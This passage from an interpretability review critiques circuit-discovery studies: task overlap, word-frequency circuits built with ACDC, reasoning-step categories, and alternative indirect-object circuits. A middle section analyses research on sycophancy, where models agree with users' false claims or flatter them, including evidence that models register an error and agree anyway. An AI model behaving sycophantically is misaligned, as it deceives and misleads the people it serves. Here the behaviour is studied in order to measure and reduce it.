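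Li and Subramani object that overlap of this kind could come from parts that every task needs rather than from a common algorithm. The objection is weaker here than for their own coarse circuits, because Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, so the MLP blocks that dominate Li and Subramani's circuits could not have inflated the figure. Merullo and colleagues also point to a circuit in GPT-2 Small for judging which number is greater that shares essentially no heads with that model's indirect-object circuit.

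Counting connections instead of parts also makes circuits look more specific. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits of edges for ten tasks in five models, and tested transfer between the tasks. Circuits for arithmetic were similar whether the problem used digits or number words. The models used different circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and to spell it out in words. Arithmetic circuits also did not support linguistic tasks such as subject–verb agreement.

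This is compatible with Li and Subramani's result, because two tasks can depend on the same MLP block but send different information through it along different edges. The tests also differ, since Li and Subramani mainly zeroed parts of the model, while Kisako and colleagues patched in activity from matched prompts, which is more selective. Kisako and colleagues found grouping by required ability rather than by vocabulary, which is roughly what a benchmark's subject labels are supposed to capture.

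Similar tasks can have overlapping circuits that still do different things. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a small transformer on ten ways of editing a string of symbols, such as reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they trained a mask to find a small set of neurons that reproduced the model's output, rather than scoring the neurons. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting (moving the first symbol to the end) overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs and about 0.09 for random sets of that size. Yet the reversing circuit got 1 percent of the swapping problems right, and the shifting circuit got none.

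The circuit for repeating a string, however, copied strings with 90 percent accuracy, while the copying circuit could not repeat them at all. This makes sense if repeating includes copying. Mondorf and colleagues also merged the circuits for repeating and reversing. The combined circuit scored 78 percent on copying a string and doubling its last symbol, a task on which neither original circuit had scored above 6 percent.

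These results suggest some modularity, but the ablation method may affect them. It held neurons outside a circuit at their average values for that circuit's own task, even when the circuit was running on another task. Those averages could push the model toward the original operation and make circuits look more specialized than they are. The model also learned only these operations, which makes it more likely to divide its computation along the same lines than a model trained on ordinary text.

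Arithmetic in different formats provides better evidence that sharing matters in ordinary models. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on the same problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4 percent with digits, 36.4 percent in English, and lower in the other two languages. For each format, they identified the 1 percent of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. The average overlap with the digit neurons was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian.

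Models with more overlap between digits and English were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. In 12 of the 13 models, the neurons for digits also contributed more to the English problems the model got right than to those it got wrong, and when they contributed little, the model almost always failed. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that symbols, code and word problems shared a small core of the most important arithmetic neurons, while lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

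In de Varda and colleagues' experiment, a modest overlap of 0.145 helped to predict which problems a model could solve. In Li and Subramani's comparison, an overlap that low would suggest unrelated tasks, since some pairs of different tasks reached 0.19. The two experiments selected neurons differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. De Varda and colleagues caution that the overlap doesn't reveal what the shared neurons compute, so a model might use the same neurons for both formats without using the same algorithm.

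## Evaluation labels taken apart: sycophancy and reasoning steps

Safety evaluations often group responses by what is wrong with them, rather than by subject or difficulty as capability benchmarks do. An evaluation of sycophancy might report how often a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim, and researchers then look for what produces sycophancy inside the model. But a model can also flatter users without agreeing with them, or agree because they are right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these behaviors are separate inside the model.

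### Three behaviors and a direction for each

They defined the behaviors using the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the right answer y*:

- **Sycophantic agreement:** the model repeats a false claim (y = c, but c ≠ y*).
- **Genuine agreement:** the model repeats a true claim (y = c = y*).
- **Sycophantic praise:** the response contains exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is true.

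If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, the response "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

The examples came from nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of factual statements on topics such as cities and Spanish words. A model that agrees with a user because it makes the same mistake isn't being sycophantic, so the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80 percent of 50 attempts under a neutral prompt. Praise can't be checked against a right answer, so they had the user claim to be a math professor at Caltech. Calling such a user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would be insincere.

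For each behavior, they averaged the residual stream at the end of the responses that showed it, and subtracted the average for the other responses:

w = mean(h with the behavior) − mean(h without it)

The result, w, is a direction in the model's activations. To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of w at one layer (h′ = h + αw) and counted how often each behavior occurred.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, although the directions partly realigned after layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

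Steering mostly changed the intended behavior. The figures below are percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Direction | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
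| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These figures are weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate than they look. Because of the filter, the unsteered model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore added the sycophantic direction, to get more agreement with false claims, and subtracted the genuine one, to get less agreement with true claims. The results would look selective even if both directions controlled agreement in general. Adding either would increase agreement with false claims but not with true ones, because the model already agreed with all of those. Subtracting either would reduce agreement with true claims but could hardly reduce it with false ones, because there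 was almost none to begin with.

A harder test avoids this problem. On 2,451 unfiltered prompts based on common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8 percent of its outputs and with true claims in 6.2 percent. Adding the sycophantic direction raised agreement with misinformation by 2.9 points and with true claims by 0.1, while adding the genuine direction raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points, respectively. These effects are small and required a steering strength of 32 instead of 4, but a general tendency to agree can't easily explain them.

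The result for praise is clearer but narrower. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and classifying the adjective it chose. A follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), found that most excessive praise is about users' work rather than the users themselves, so this test misses the most common kind.

### Sycophantic agreement is also a false answer

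Even if the two agreement directions are distinct, they need not belong to separate mechanisms, because the two behaviors also differ in whether the answer is true. Suppose the model's activity has one direction, a, for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular one, t, for the answer being true. With equal numbers of each combination, the method above would return a multiple of a − t for sycophantic agreement and of a + t for genuine agreement. Their cosine similarity would be

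(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

In early layers, where the model has not yet computed whether the answer is true, t is close to zero and the similarity is close to 1. Once t is as strong as a, the similarity is 0. Two general signals could therefore produce the observed pattern without any signal specific to sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

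*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides evidence that truth matters in sycophancy. Pandey ranked attention heads in twelve open models twice, first by how much their output differed between users' wrong and right claims, and then between isolated false and true statements. The two rankings shared a median of 67 percent of their top heads. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 percent.

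Pandey describes this as a shared circuit for sycophancy and lying. However, both rankings compare false claims with true ones, so heads that detect errors would rank highest in both. When Pandey used a comparison that did not involve correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 of 15 heads to 5. The silencing result is more informative because it shows that these heads help the model resist a mistaken user. It also supports Pandey's conclusion that the model can register an error and still agree.

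### What a single direction hides

A direction computed from a mixture of behaviors can affect all of them, so earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" without separating its parts. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that steering this way might suppress truthful agreement, or reduce one kind of sycophancy but not another.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found the first of these problems in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Buchan presented opposite opinions, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats", in separate conversations. On seven topics, the model agreed with both opinions an average of 93 percent of the time. Steering with a single agree–disagree direction cut this agreement by 89 percent but also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20 percent. An evaluation that used only false factual claims would have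 missed this damage, because the model hardly ever agreed with those claims even before steering.

The behavior also depended on how the prompt framed the exchange. The original prompt told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation and asked for its genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis. Without steering, agreement on the seven topics was 93 percent with this prompt, 5 percent with a neutral prompt that left out these instructions, and 2 percent with a prompt asking for an expert's honest assessment. The steering direction, computed from casual conversations, did more harm under the neutral prompt, even though there was almost no sycophancy to remove. At half the original strength, it reduced agreement with correct facts from 100 to 70 percent, compared with a drop of 3 points in casual conversation.

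### Giving in on facts and on opinions

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) split sycophantic agreement further, into giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. In their dialogues, the assistant first disagrees with the user, who then objects with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong". They used the models' own replies to train linear probes (classifiers that score activity along one direction) to tell giving in from standing firm. They then tested each probe on the other kind of dialogue. A score of 0.5 below means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

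| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts: tested on facts, opinions | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinions: tested on opinions, facts | 0.93, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Classifier that sees only the words: facts, opinions | 0.97, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity of the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Gemma seems to have one direction for both kinds of sycophancy, while Llama seems to have two. Steering results support this. In Gemma, each direction changed the other kind of sycophancy about as much as its own. In Llama, the opinion direction changed the rate of giving in on facts by 11 points, compared with 22 for the fact direction. The fact direction changed the rate of sycophancy on opinions by 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion direction.

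But the classifier that uses only the words does nearly as well as Gemma's probes. Replies that give in often contain stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right", and Gemma's shared direction may partly reflect the use of these phrases in both kinds of dialogue. Steering doesn't rule this out, because making a model more likely to begin with such a phrase would also make it give in more often.

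Distinguishing the two kinds had some practical benefit. With one combined direction, Baez and colleagues could reduce Llama's sycophancy to 11 percent on facts and 14 percent on opinions before its responses got worse. Using two separate directions lowered those rates to 9 and 7 percent. Some improvement was likely anyway, because they could adjust two steering strengths instead of one.

Pandey also compared facts with opinions and found nearly perpendicular directions in all five models tested, including two from the Gemma family. Both the models and the comparisons differ from those of Baez and colleagues. Pandey's direction for facts separates wrong claims from right ones, while the direction for opinions separates agreeing from disagreeing. Baez and colleagues compared giving in with standing firm for both facts and opinions. Two directions are more likely to match if researchers define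 them by the same contrast.

### Separate directions, shared heads

A split is most likely to come from the prompts when researchers write a different prompt for each category. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B three personas, which agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. K-means perfectly separated the model's activity under the three personas, as expected, since the prompts contained different instructions. A probe still identified the category 96.7 percent of the time without personas, in situations written to create each kind of pressure. Those situations also differ in wording, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be picking up regularities in the text.

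Their abstract says the three kinds rely on "distinct attention circuitry", but the detailed results describe a largely shared set of heads. Of the 96 heads they examined, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two, and none was specific to approval or conflict avoidance.

Adding the approval directions to the activity of a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the shift in behavior. But removing them from a run with the approval persona had less than 1 percent of the effect of erasing the layer's activity, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. A direction can therefore be enough to induce a behavior even if the model doesn't need it to produce that behavior.

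Different steering directions can also work through overlapping circuits. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compares directions for refusing requests, computed in three ways. The directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits through which they affected the output were largely shared. About 90 percent or more of the edges in a smaller circuit also appeared in a larger circuit for another direction, and each circuit could carry the effect of the other directions. All three directions were for the same behavior, so this doesn't show that praise and agreement share a circuit. Testing whether the circuit for one can carry the effect of the other would be more informative.

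### Sorting the steps of reasoning

Labels for reasoning raise the same problem. "Thinking models" are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and researchers often label the steps with terms such as backtracking or checking. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) instead used sparse autoencoders to find the categories. They averaged the model's activity over each sentence and trained autoencoders with only 5 to 50 features, compared with tens of thousands in those used for feature circuits. Each feature became a category, so the number of features in the autoencoder set the number of categories. A language model then read examples from each category and gave it a name.

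To choose the number of categories, Venhoff and colleagues tried ten values at six layers in each of nine thinking models. They used a language model to score each set of categories on whether the model could sort sentences using the category descriptions, how confidently sentences fit their categories, and how many pairs of categories differed in meaning. The score generally rose with the number of categories, so it did not by itself favor a small set. They chose between 5 and 15 categories, around the point where adding more improved the score less.

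To check the categories for one model, they trained the autoencoder five times with 15 features, and on average 93.3 percent of the features matched between runs. Human-written labels agreed with 14 of the 15 category names. The 15 categories are therefore reproducible and recognizable, but a set of 10 or 30 might be too.

Venhoff and colleagues also tested whether the categories were useful for steering. Developers usually make a thinking model by further training a "base" model. The researchers ran both together, and wherever the two predicted different next tokens, they used the autoencoder to identify the thinking model's category and added a matching direction to the base model. For thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, this method closed about 76 percent of the gap in math performance. For those trained to imitate another model's reasoning, it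 closed about 11 percent. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method closed about 77 percent of the gap, and choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28 percent, so the choice of category matters. But Venhoff and colleagues trained each direction on the positions assigned to its category, so another consistent way of dividing the positions might also have worked better than random choices. None of their four ablations varied the number of categories.

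Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, used an autoencoder with a much larger dictionary of 2,048 features, mainly on a thinking model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-5 labeled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and they looked for the features most active on each label instead of treating each feature as a category. They call the method unsupervised, which is true of the autoencoder's training, but people chose the labels in advance.

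Features for reflection and backtracking formed visible clusters, although the two were harder to separate from each other than from the rest. Before steering, Zhang and colleagues removed features that were strongly active for several behaviors, which made the remaining directions more distinct. Steering changed the number of reflection steps on a set of competition math problems from 90.5 to between 58.6 and 166.9, depending on its strength and sign. The directions also worked on science and logic questions outside the autoencoder's training data.

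Zhang and colleagues also searched the same dictionary for features that made the model more certain of its next token. Steering with the resulting "confidence" direction reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Researchers could therefore use the dictionary to treat reflection and backtracking as two behaviors or as two signs of low confidence.

Wording could explain these findings too. The confidence direction made "Wait" and "Alternatively" less common at the start of steps, and these words are also obvious cues for labeling a step as reflection or backtracking. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) shows that a feature can separate reasoning from other text just by responding to such cues. Its stated limitations are that its tests mainly concern single features and that reasoning could be spread across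 many. Rewriting the steps without the cue words but with the same reasoning would help show whether the reflection features respond to more than vocabulary.

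## Circuits that differ while the computation stays the same: common and rare tokens

Two circuits can differ because the model computes something differently, or because the discovery method selected different parts of the same computation. Comparing tasks or wordings can't easily separate these explanations, since a new wording may require a new mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the task and prompt pattern fixed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and changed only how common the words were. They still found different circuits but little evidence of different mechanisms, a mismatch they call "phantom specialization".

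### A copying task with common and rare words

In the task, a model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. Language models usually solve such problems by induction, which takes two steps. In the two-layer example in *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), a previous token head in the first layer combines each token with the one before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the pair whose first token matches the current token and copies the second.

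Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in The Pile, the training data of the Pythia models, and sorted the words into frequency bands. The main experiment used four bands, covering about 1.3 to 186 occurrences per million tokens. Because rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalized, they used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across bands, which left 703 words per band. A control condition mixed all four bands in proportion to the words' frequency.

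"Rare" is relative here. The training data contain about 300 billion tokens, so even the least common word in these bands occurred more than 380,000 times. An even rarer band had too few suitable words for the main comparison.

They tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they generated three sets of prompts and found a circuit from each, 75 in total. The four larger models were at least 92.9 percent accurate on every band, so rare words made the task only slightly harder for them. The smallest model's accuracy ranged from 30 percent on the rarest band to 67 percent on the most common.

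### How greedy pruning chooses edges

They found the circuits with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced. ACDC starts with the whole model and removes edges one at a time, working backward from the output:

1. Choose a component and one of the edges that feed into it.
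2. Replace what this edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier also keep their corrupted values.
3. Measure how much this increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's output and the remaining circuit's output.
4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, keep it.

In symbols, ACDC removes edge e if

D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

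where G is the full model, H is what remains of the circuit, and D is the divergence. For the copying task, the corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random words from the same band, so there is no earlier sequence to match.

EAP and EAP-IG estimate every edge's effect in the intact model, whereas ACDC measures each edge's effect after removing others. ACDC is greedy because it never revisits a decision, even though early decisions affect later ones. Conmy and colleagues showed this in a toy model where either of two attention heads can produce the output alone. ACDC removed the first head it tested and then had to keep the second.

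Small differences in the data can have the same effect as changing the order in which ACDC tests edges. Suppose edges a and b can each carry the necessary information, the threshold τ is 0.001, and ACDC tests a first. If removing a increases the divergence by 0.0009 on common words, ACDC removes it, and b becomes indispensable. If the increase is 0.0011 on rare words, ACDC keeps a and can then remove b. The circuit for common words then contains b and the circuit for rare words contains a, although the model uses both edges for both kinds of words.

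Bayat Makou and colleagues think this is why their circuits differ. To check, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG. Of the edges that ACDC selected in only one condition, 59 to 84 percent ranked too low to be included in an EAP-IG circuit of the same size, compared with 20 to 32 percent of the edges it selected in all five conditions. The edges that varied were therefore mostly marginal, as the explanation predicts. The check is indirect because their software did not save ACDC's measurements of how close each edge came to the threshold.

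### Different edges, similar accuracy

In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words tended to be larger. In the 410-million-parameter model, for example, the circuits for the rarest band contained 4.9 percent of all edges, compared with 4.1 percent for the most common. The differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the smallest model showed the opposite trend.

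The table compares how much the circuits overlapped with how well they worked. "Other conditions" includes the control.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
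| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, circuits for different bands overlapped by about 0.37, while circuits from repeated runs on the same band overlapped by only 0.39. Word frequency had a statistically reliable influence on which edges ACDC chose, but most of the variation came from running ACDC on a new sample. Someone who found only one circuit per band might have concluded from the low overlap that the model processes common and rare words differently.

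Accuracy also depended on the direction of transfer, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92 percent accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 72 percent accurate on the rarer ones. The rarer bands' own circuits averaged about 83 percent on those same prompts, 11 points higher than the circuits from the common bands. This gap was 4 to 9 points in the other three larger models.

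The circuits for common and rare words are therefore not fully interchangeable, because those for common words leave out something that helps with rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain a greater share of the smaller circuits' edges than the reverse. That explanation is plausible, and one-way transfer is weak evidence of a second mechanism anyway.

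### Edges outside the common core

To see what the varying edges do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a universal core, the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions. They added the edges they call band-specific and measured the gain in accuracy on each condition:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own condition

The efficiency was between 0.81 and 0.97. It would be near 0 if the added edges helped only one band, and 1 if they helped all bands equally. In the largest model, the edges raised accuracy by 76 points on their own condition and by 73 points on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point.

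However, the test seems to have added more than the edges unique to one band. In every model, the gain on a circuit's own condition equals the full circuit's accuracy minus the core's. The gains on other conditions likewise match the full circuits' accuracy there. The added edges therefore appear to include all of the circuit's edges outside the core, even those shared by four of the five conditions. If so, the test repeats the table's comparison with the core's accuracy subtracted and is not independent evidence.

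Edges unique to one band provide more direct evidence. They contributed almost nothing to accuracy, and only about 1 percent of them appeared in all three runs on their band, compared with 57 to 82 percent of edges in the universal core. If the model had a special mechanism for a band, repeated runs should have found its edges more consistently.

The universal core is not a sufficient circuit. It retained 71 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 percent in the largest. This makes sense if ACDC chooses between alternatives. If some runs keep a and others keep b, the edges common to all runs will include neither. Requiring an edge to appear in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the missing accuracy in the four larger models. These edges still varied somewhat by band. In the largest model, the sets for different bands overlapped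 by 0.66, compared with 0.37 for the full circuits.

The universal core contains the expected mechanism. All 25 attention heads in the largest model that attend from the final word to the answer, as induction heads should, belong to the core.

A small advantage for a circuit's own band remained, averaging 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation method, because it disappeared when they replaced the removed edges' activity with zero. But with zero ablation, the three largest models' circuits performed near chance, which left little room for an advantage to appear. When they used average activity instead, the advantage in those three models was 5 to 7 points, but this was not statistically significant, so the cause is still uncertain.

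### Swapping internal states between bands

The researchers also ran a test that did not depend on circuits. In the full model, they took the residual stream at the final word of a prompt from one band, patched it into a run on a prompt from another band, and counted how often the model then gave the first prompt's answer. At the most effective layer, this happened at least 94 percent of the time in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points on average.

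This is weaker evidence than it looks that the models represent common and rare words in the same way, because the best layer was the last one in three of the five models. At that point the model computes its prediction directly from the residual stream, so replacing the stream replaces the prediction, and the test succeeds whenever the model answered the first prompt correctly. In the other two models, only two layers remained after the best one. The test therefore shows that the answers reach the output in the same format, but provides little information about how the model found them.

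One difference in processing appeared earlier in the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer to estimate when the model settled on its final output. In the largest model, this happened about seven layers later for the rarest band than for the most common, or about five layers later with a calibrated version of the technique. All five models showed a delay, and its cause is unknown. Even if the shared edges carry out the same copying procedure for common and rare tokens, the procedure does not run identically for both.

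### Restoring whole components

These comparisons used edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that ACDC selected. Many researchers instead use component-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. The largest Pythia model has about 80,000 edges and 400 components, so each component has about 200 outgoing edges on average. If ACDC selects only one of them, component-level evaluation also keeps the other 199 or so.

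The effect was largest for the universal core. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, the core's accuracy was 12 percent with only the selected edges and about 97 percent with all the outgoing edges of the same components. That is a difference of 85 points, compared with 22 in the smallest model. However, the core was deliberately incomplete. The full circuits in the largest model were already 88 percent accurate with only their selected edges, so their scores had much less room to rise.

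Component-level evaluation would have hidden this pattern, because the core would have looked like a nearly complete explanation and nobody would have noticed that the rest of the computation could run through different edges. It can also hide real specialization when two behaviors use the same heads but different information passes between those heads. In that case, it restores both sets of connections and makes each circuit appear to work for both behaviors.

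### A model with two known mechanisms

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a difference that existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules and used a cue at the start of the prompt to indicate which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorized table.

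Seven models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked whether disabling attention heads in the upper three of the four layers damaged copying but not memory, and whether disabling the MLP blocks there damaged memory but not copying. In the six models that passed, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help under the other.

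The procedure can detect separate mechanisms when one depends mainly on attention and the other on MLP blocks. This is an easy case, because the researchers chose the models in which the separation was clear. They acknowledge that the control doesn't show whether the tests would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary language model, where the mechanisms might share many parts.

### Agreement between common and rare nouns

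They also repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, using prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". The main analysis used three frequency bands with matched word lengths. Circuits transferred well, with efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99. On average, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

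The circuits showed less apparent specialization than in the copying task. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated runs on one band, and in one model they overlapped more. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better from common nouns to rare ones than the reverse. This supports the view that circuit size, not word frequency itself, caused the opposite asymmetry in the copying task. In one model, however, circuits had a statistically significant advantage of 1.9 points on their own band.

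All these prompts follow the same sentence pattern, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that agreement circuits for two groups of templates share almost no edges.

### Differences the tests could miss

Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that, in the copying task, their transfer test could reliably detect a circuit's average advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The estimate is approximate because the comparisons reuse the same circuits and so are not fully independent.

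ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all prompt positions at once, so a circuit would transfer between common and rare words even if they used the same edge at different positions. To check for this, the researchers used EAP-IG to estimate how much each shared edge mattered at each position. The patterns were less similar between frequency bands than between repeated runs on one band. The difference was tiny but statistically clear, and the researchers did not test whether it affected what the circuits do.

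Transfer between circuits made of edges also can't show whether a head uses different features for different bands. This limitation is serious for other comparisons, since the indirect-object circuits for the two name orders share heads that communicate through different signals.

The main result comes from one family of models and a task chosen because it seems to have only one mechanism. Such a task is a good test of whether circuits can differ while the mechanism stays the same, but the result doesn't show how often this happens. Finding out how many circuits the model can use for one task would require a deliberate search for alternatives.

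### Before claiming two mechanisms

Together with the earlier transfer tests, these results suggest a procedure for researchers who find different circuits for two conditions:

1. **Measure the noise.** Find several circuits for each condition from fresh samples, and check whether circuits from different conditions differ more than repeated runs on one condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that most runs select.
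2. **Test every circuit on every condition.** Keep only the selected edges, and compare the result with both the target condition's own circuit and the full model. Report each direction separately, because an average can hide a one-way failure.
3. **Change the method.** Repeat the comparison with other circuit sizes, another form of ablation and another discovery algorithm. In the copying task, EAP-IG selected largely different edges from ACDC but also found no consistent advantage on a circuit's own band.
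4. **Intervene on the model directly.** If transfer still fails in both directions, look for parts whose removal damages the first behavior but not the second, and other parts for which the reverse is true.
5. **Run a control.** Apply the same tests to a model known to have two mechanisms, preferably ones that are as hard to separate as those in question.

Even if a circuit transfers, researchers still need to check positions and features before concluding that the mechanism is the same. A large circuit can also transfer because it contains two mechanisms.

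The two groups of agreement templates have not passed the second step. The change from names to letters in the indirect-object task has passed it, but still needs the direct intervention. Testing this thoroughly takes a lot of compute. Finding the 75 circuits for the copying task, including the search for suitable thresholds, took about 736 GPU hours on models that are small by current standards.

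## Several circuits for one fixed task

In the copying task, redrawing the examples was enough to change much of a circuit, even within one frequency band. Researchers can also look for a different circuit on purpose.

### Searching for a second circuit

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue against the assumption that a language model has a single, or nearly single, mechanism for each ability. Their method builds on DiscoGP, which learns a circuit by training instead of scoring each edge. Every edge e gets an adjustable number lₑ, and σ(lₑ), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the search favors keeping that edge. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the model's weights alone. It rewards circuits that give the right answers, use few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. Chen and colleagues add a penalty for reusing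 edges from earlier circuits:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), for every edge e in R

Here R is the set of edges already used and |E| is the number of edges in the model. A new search can keep an edge in R only if the edge helps enough to outweigh the penalty. To test a circuit, they set all edges outside it to zero. They call a subgraph that can do the task with the other edges at zero a "sheaf", and say that their findings also apply to circuits.

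Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289, each about 4 percent of the model. Both circuits gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of their combined edges. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would overlap by only about 1.9 percent. On eight other tests of grammar and code completion, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 percent, and every circuit was at least 91 percent accurate.

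The two indirect-object circuits differ much less in their components than in the connections they use between them. They share 64 percent of their components, but two random selections of the same size would overlap by about 54 percent, because each circuit contains around 70 percent of all the components.

Without the penalty, the circuits found by two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5 percent. This is the better baseline for ordinary research, since few people try to find the most dissimilar circuit possible. The overlap is still low for two circuits found by the same method for the same task in the same model.

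### Twenty circuits and three edges

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalized search 20 times. The circuits had an average of 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6 percent. Together they used 7,382 edges, about 23 percent of the model's edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. The circuits from 20 searches without the penalty had 20 edges in common.

The paper treats this tiny intersection as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core. But 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges turn out to be important. With everything else set to zero, they still choose the right name more than 90 percent of the time. Within them, Chen and colleagues found a circuit of just three edges that is 86.7 percent accurate:

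1. from the input to the first MLP block
2. from that block to the value input of attention head 10.7, which determines what the head copies
3. from head 10.7 to the output

The three-edge circuit includes head 10.7, one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, which lower the score of any name they attend to. The circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. John appears twice and Mary once, so John's score should fall further, leaving Mary ahead. If this is right, the circuit succeeds by penalizing the more frequent name. In the full model, the same head mostly attends to Mary and so lowers the right answer's score.

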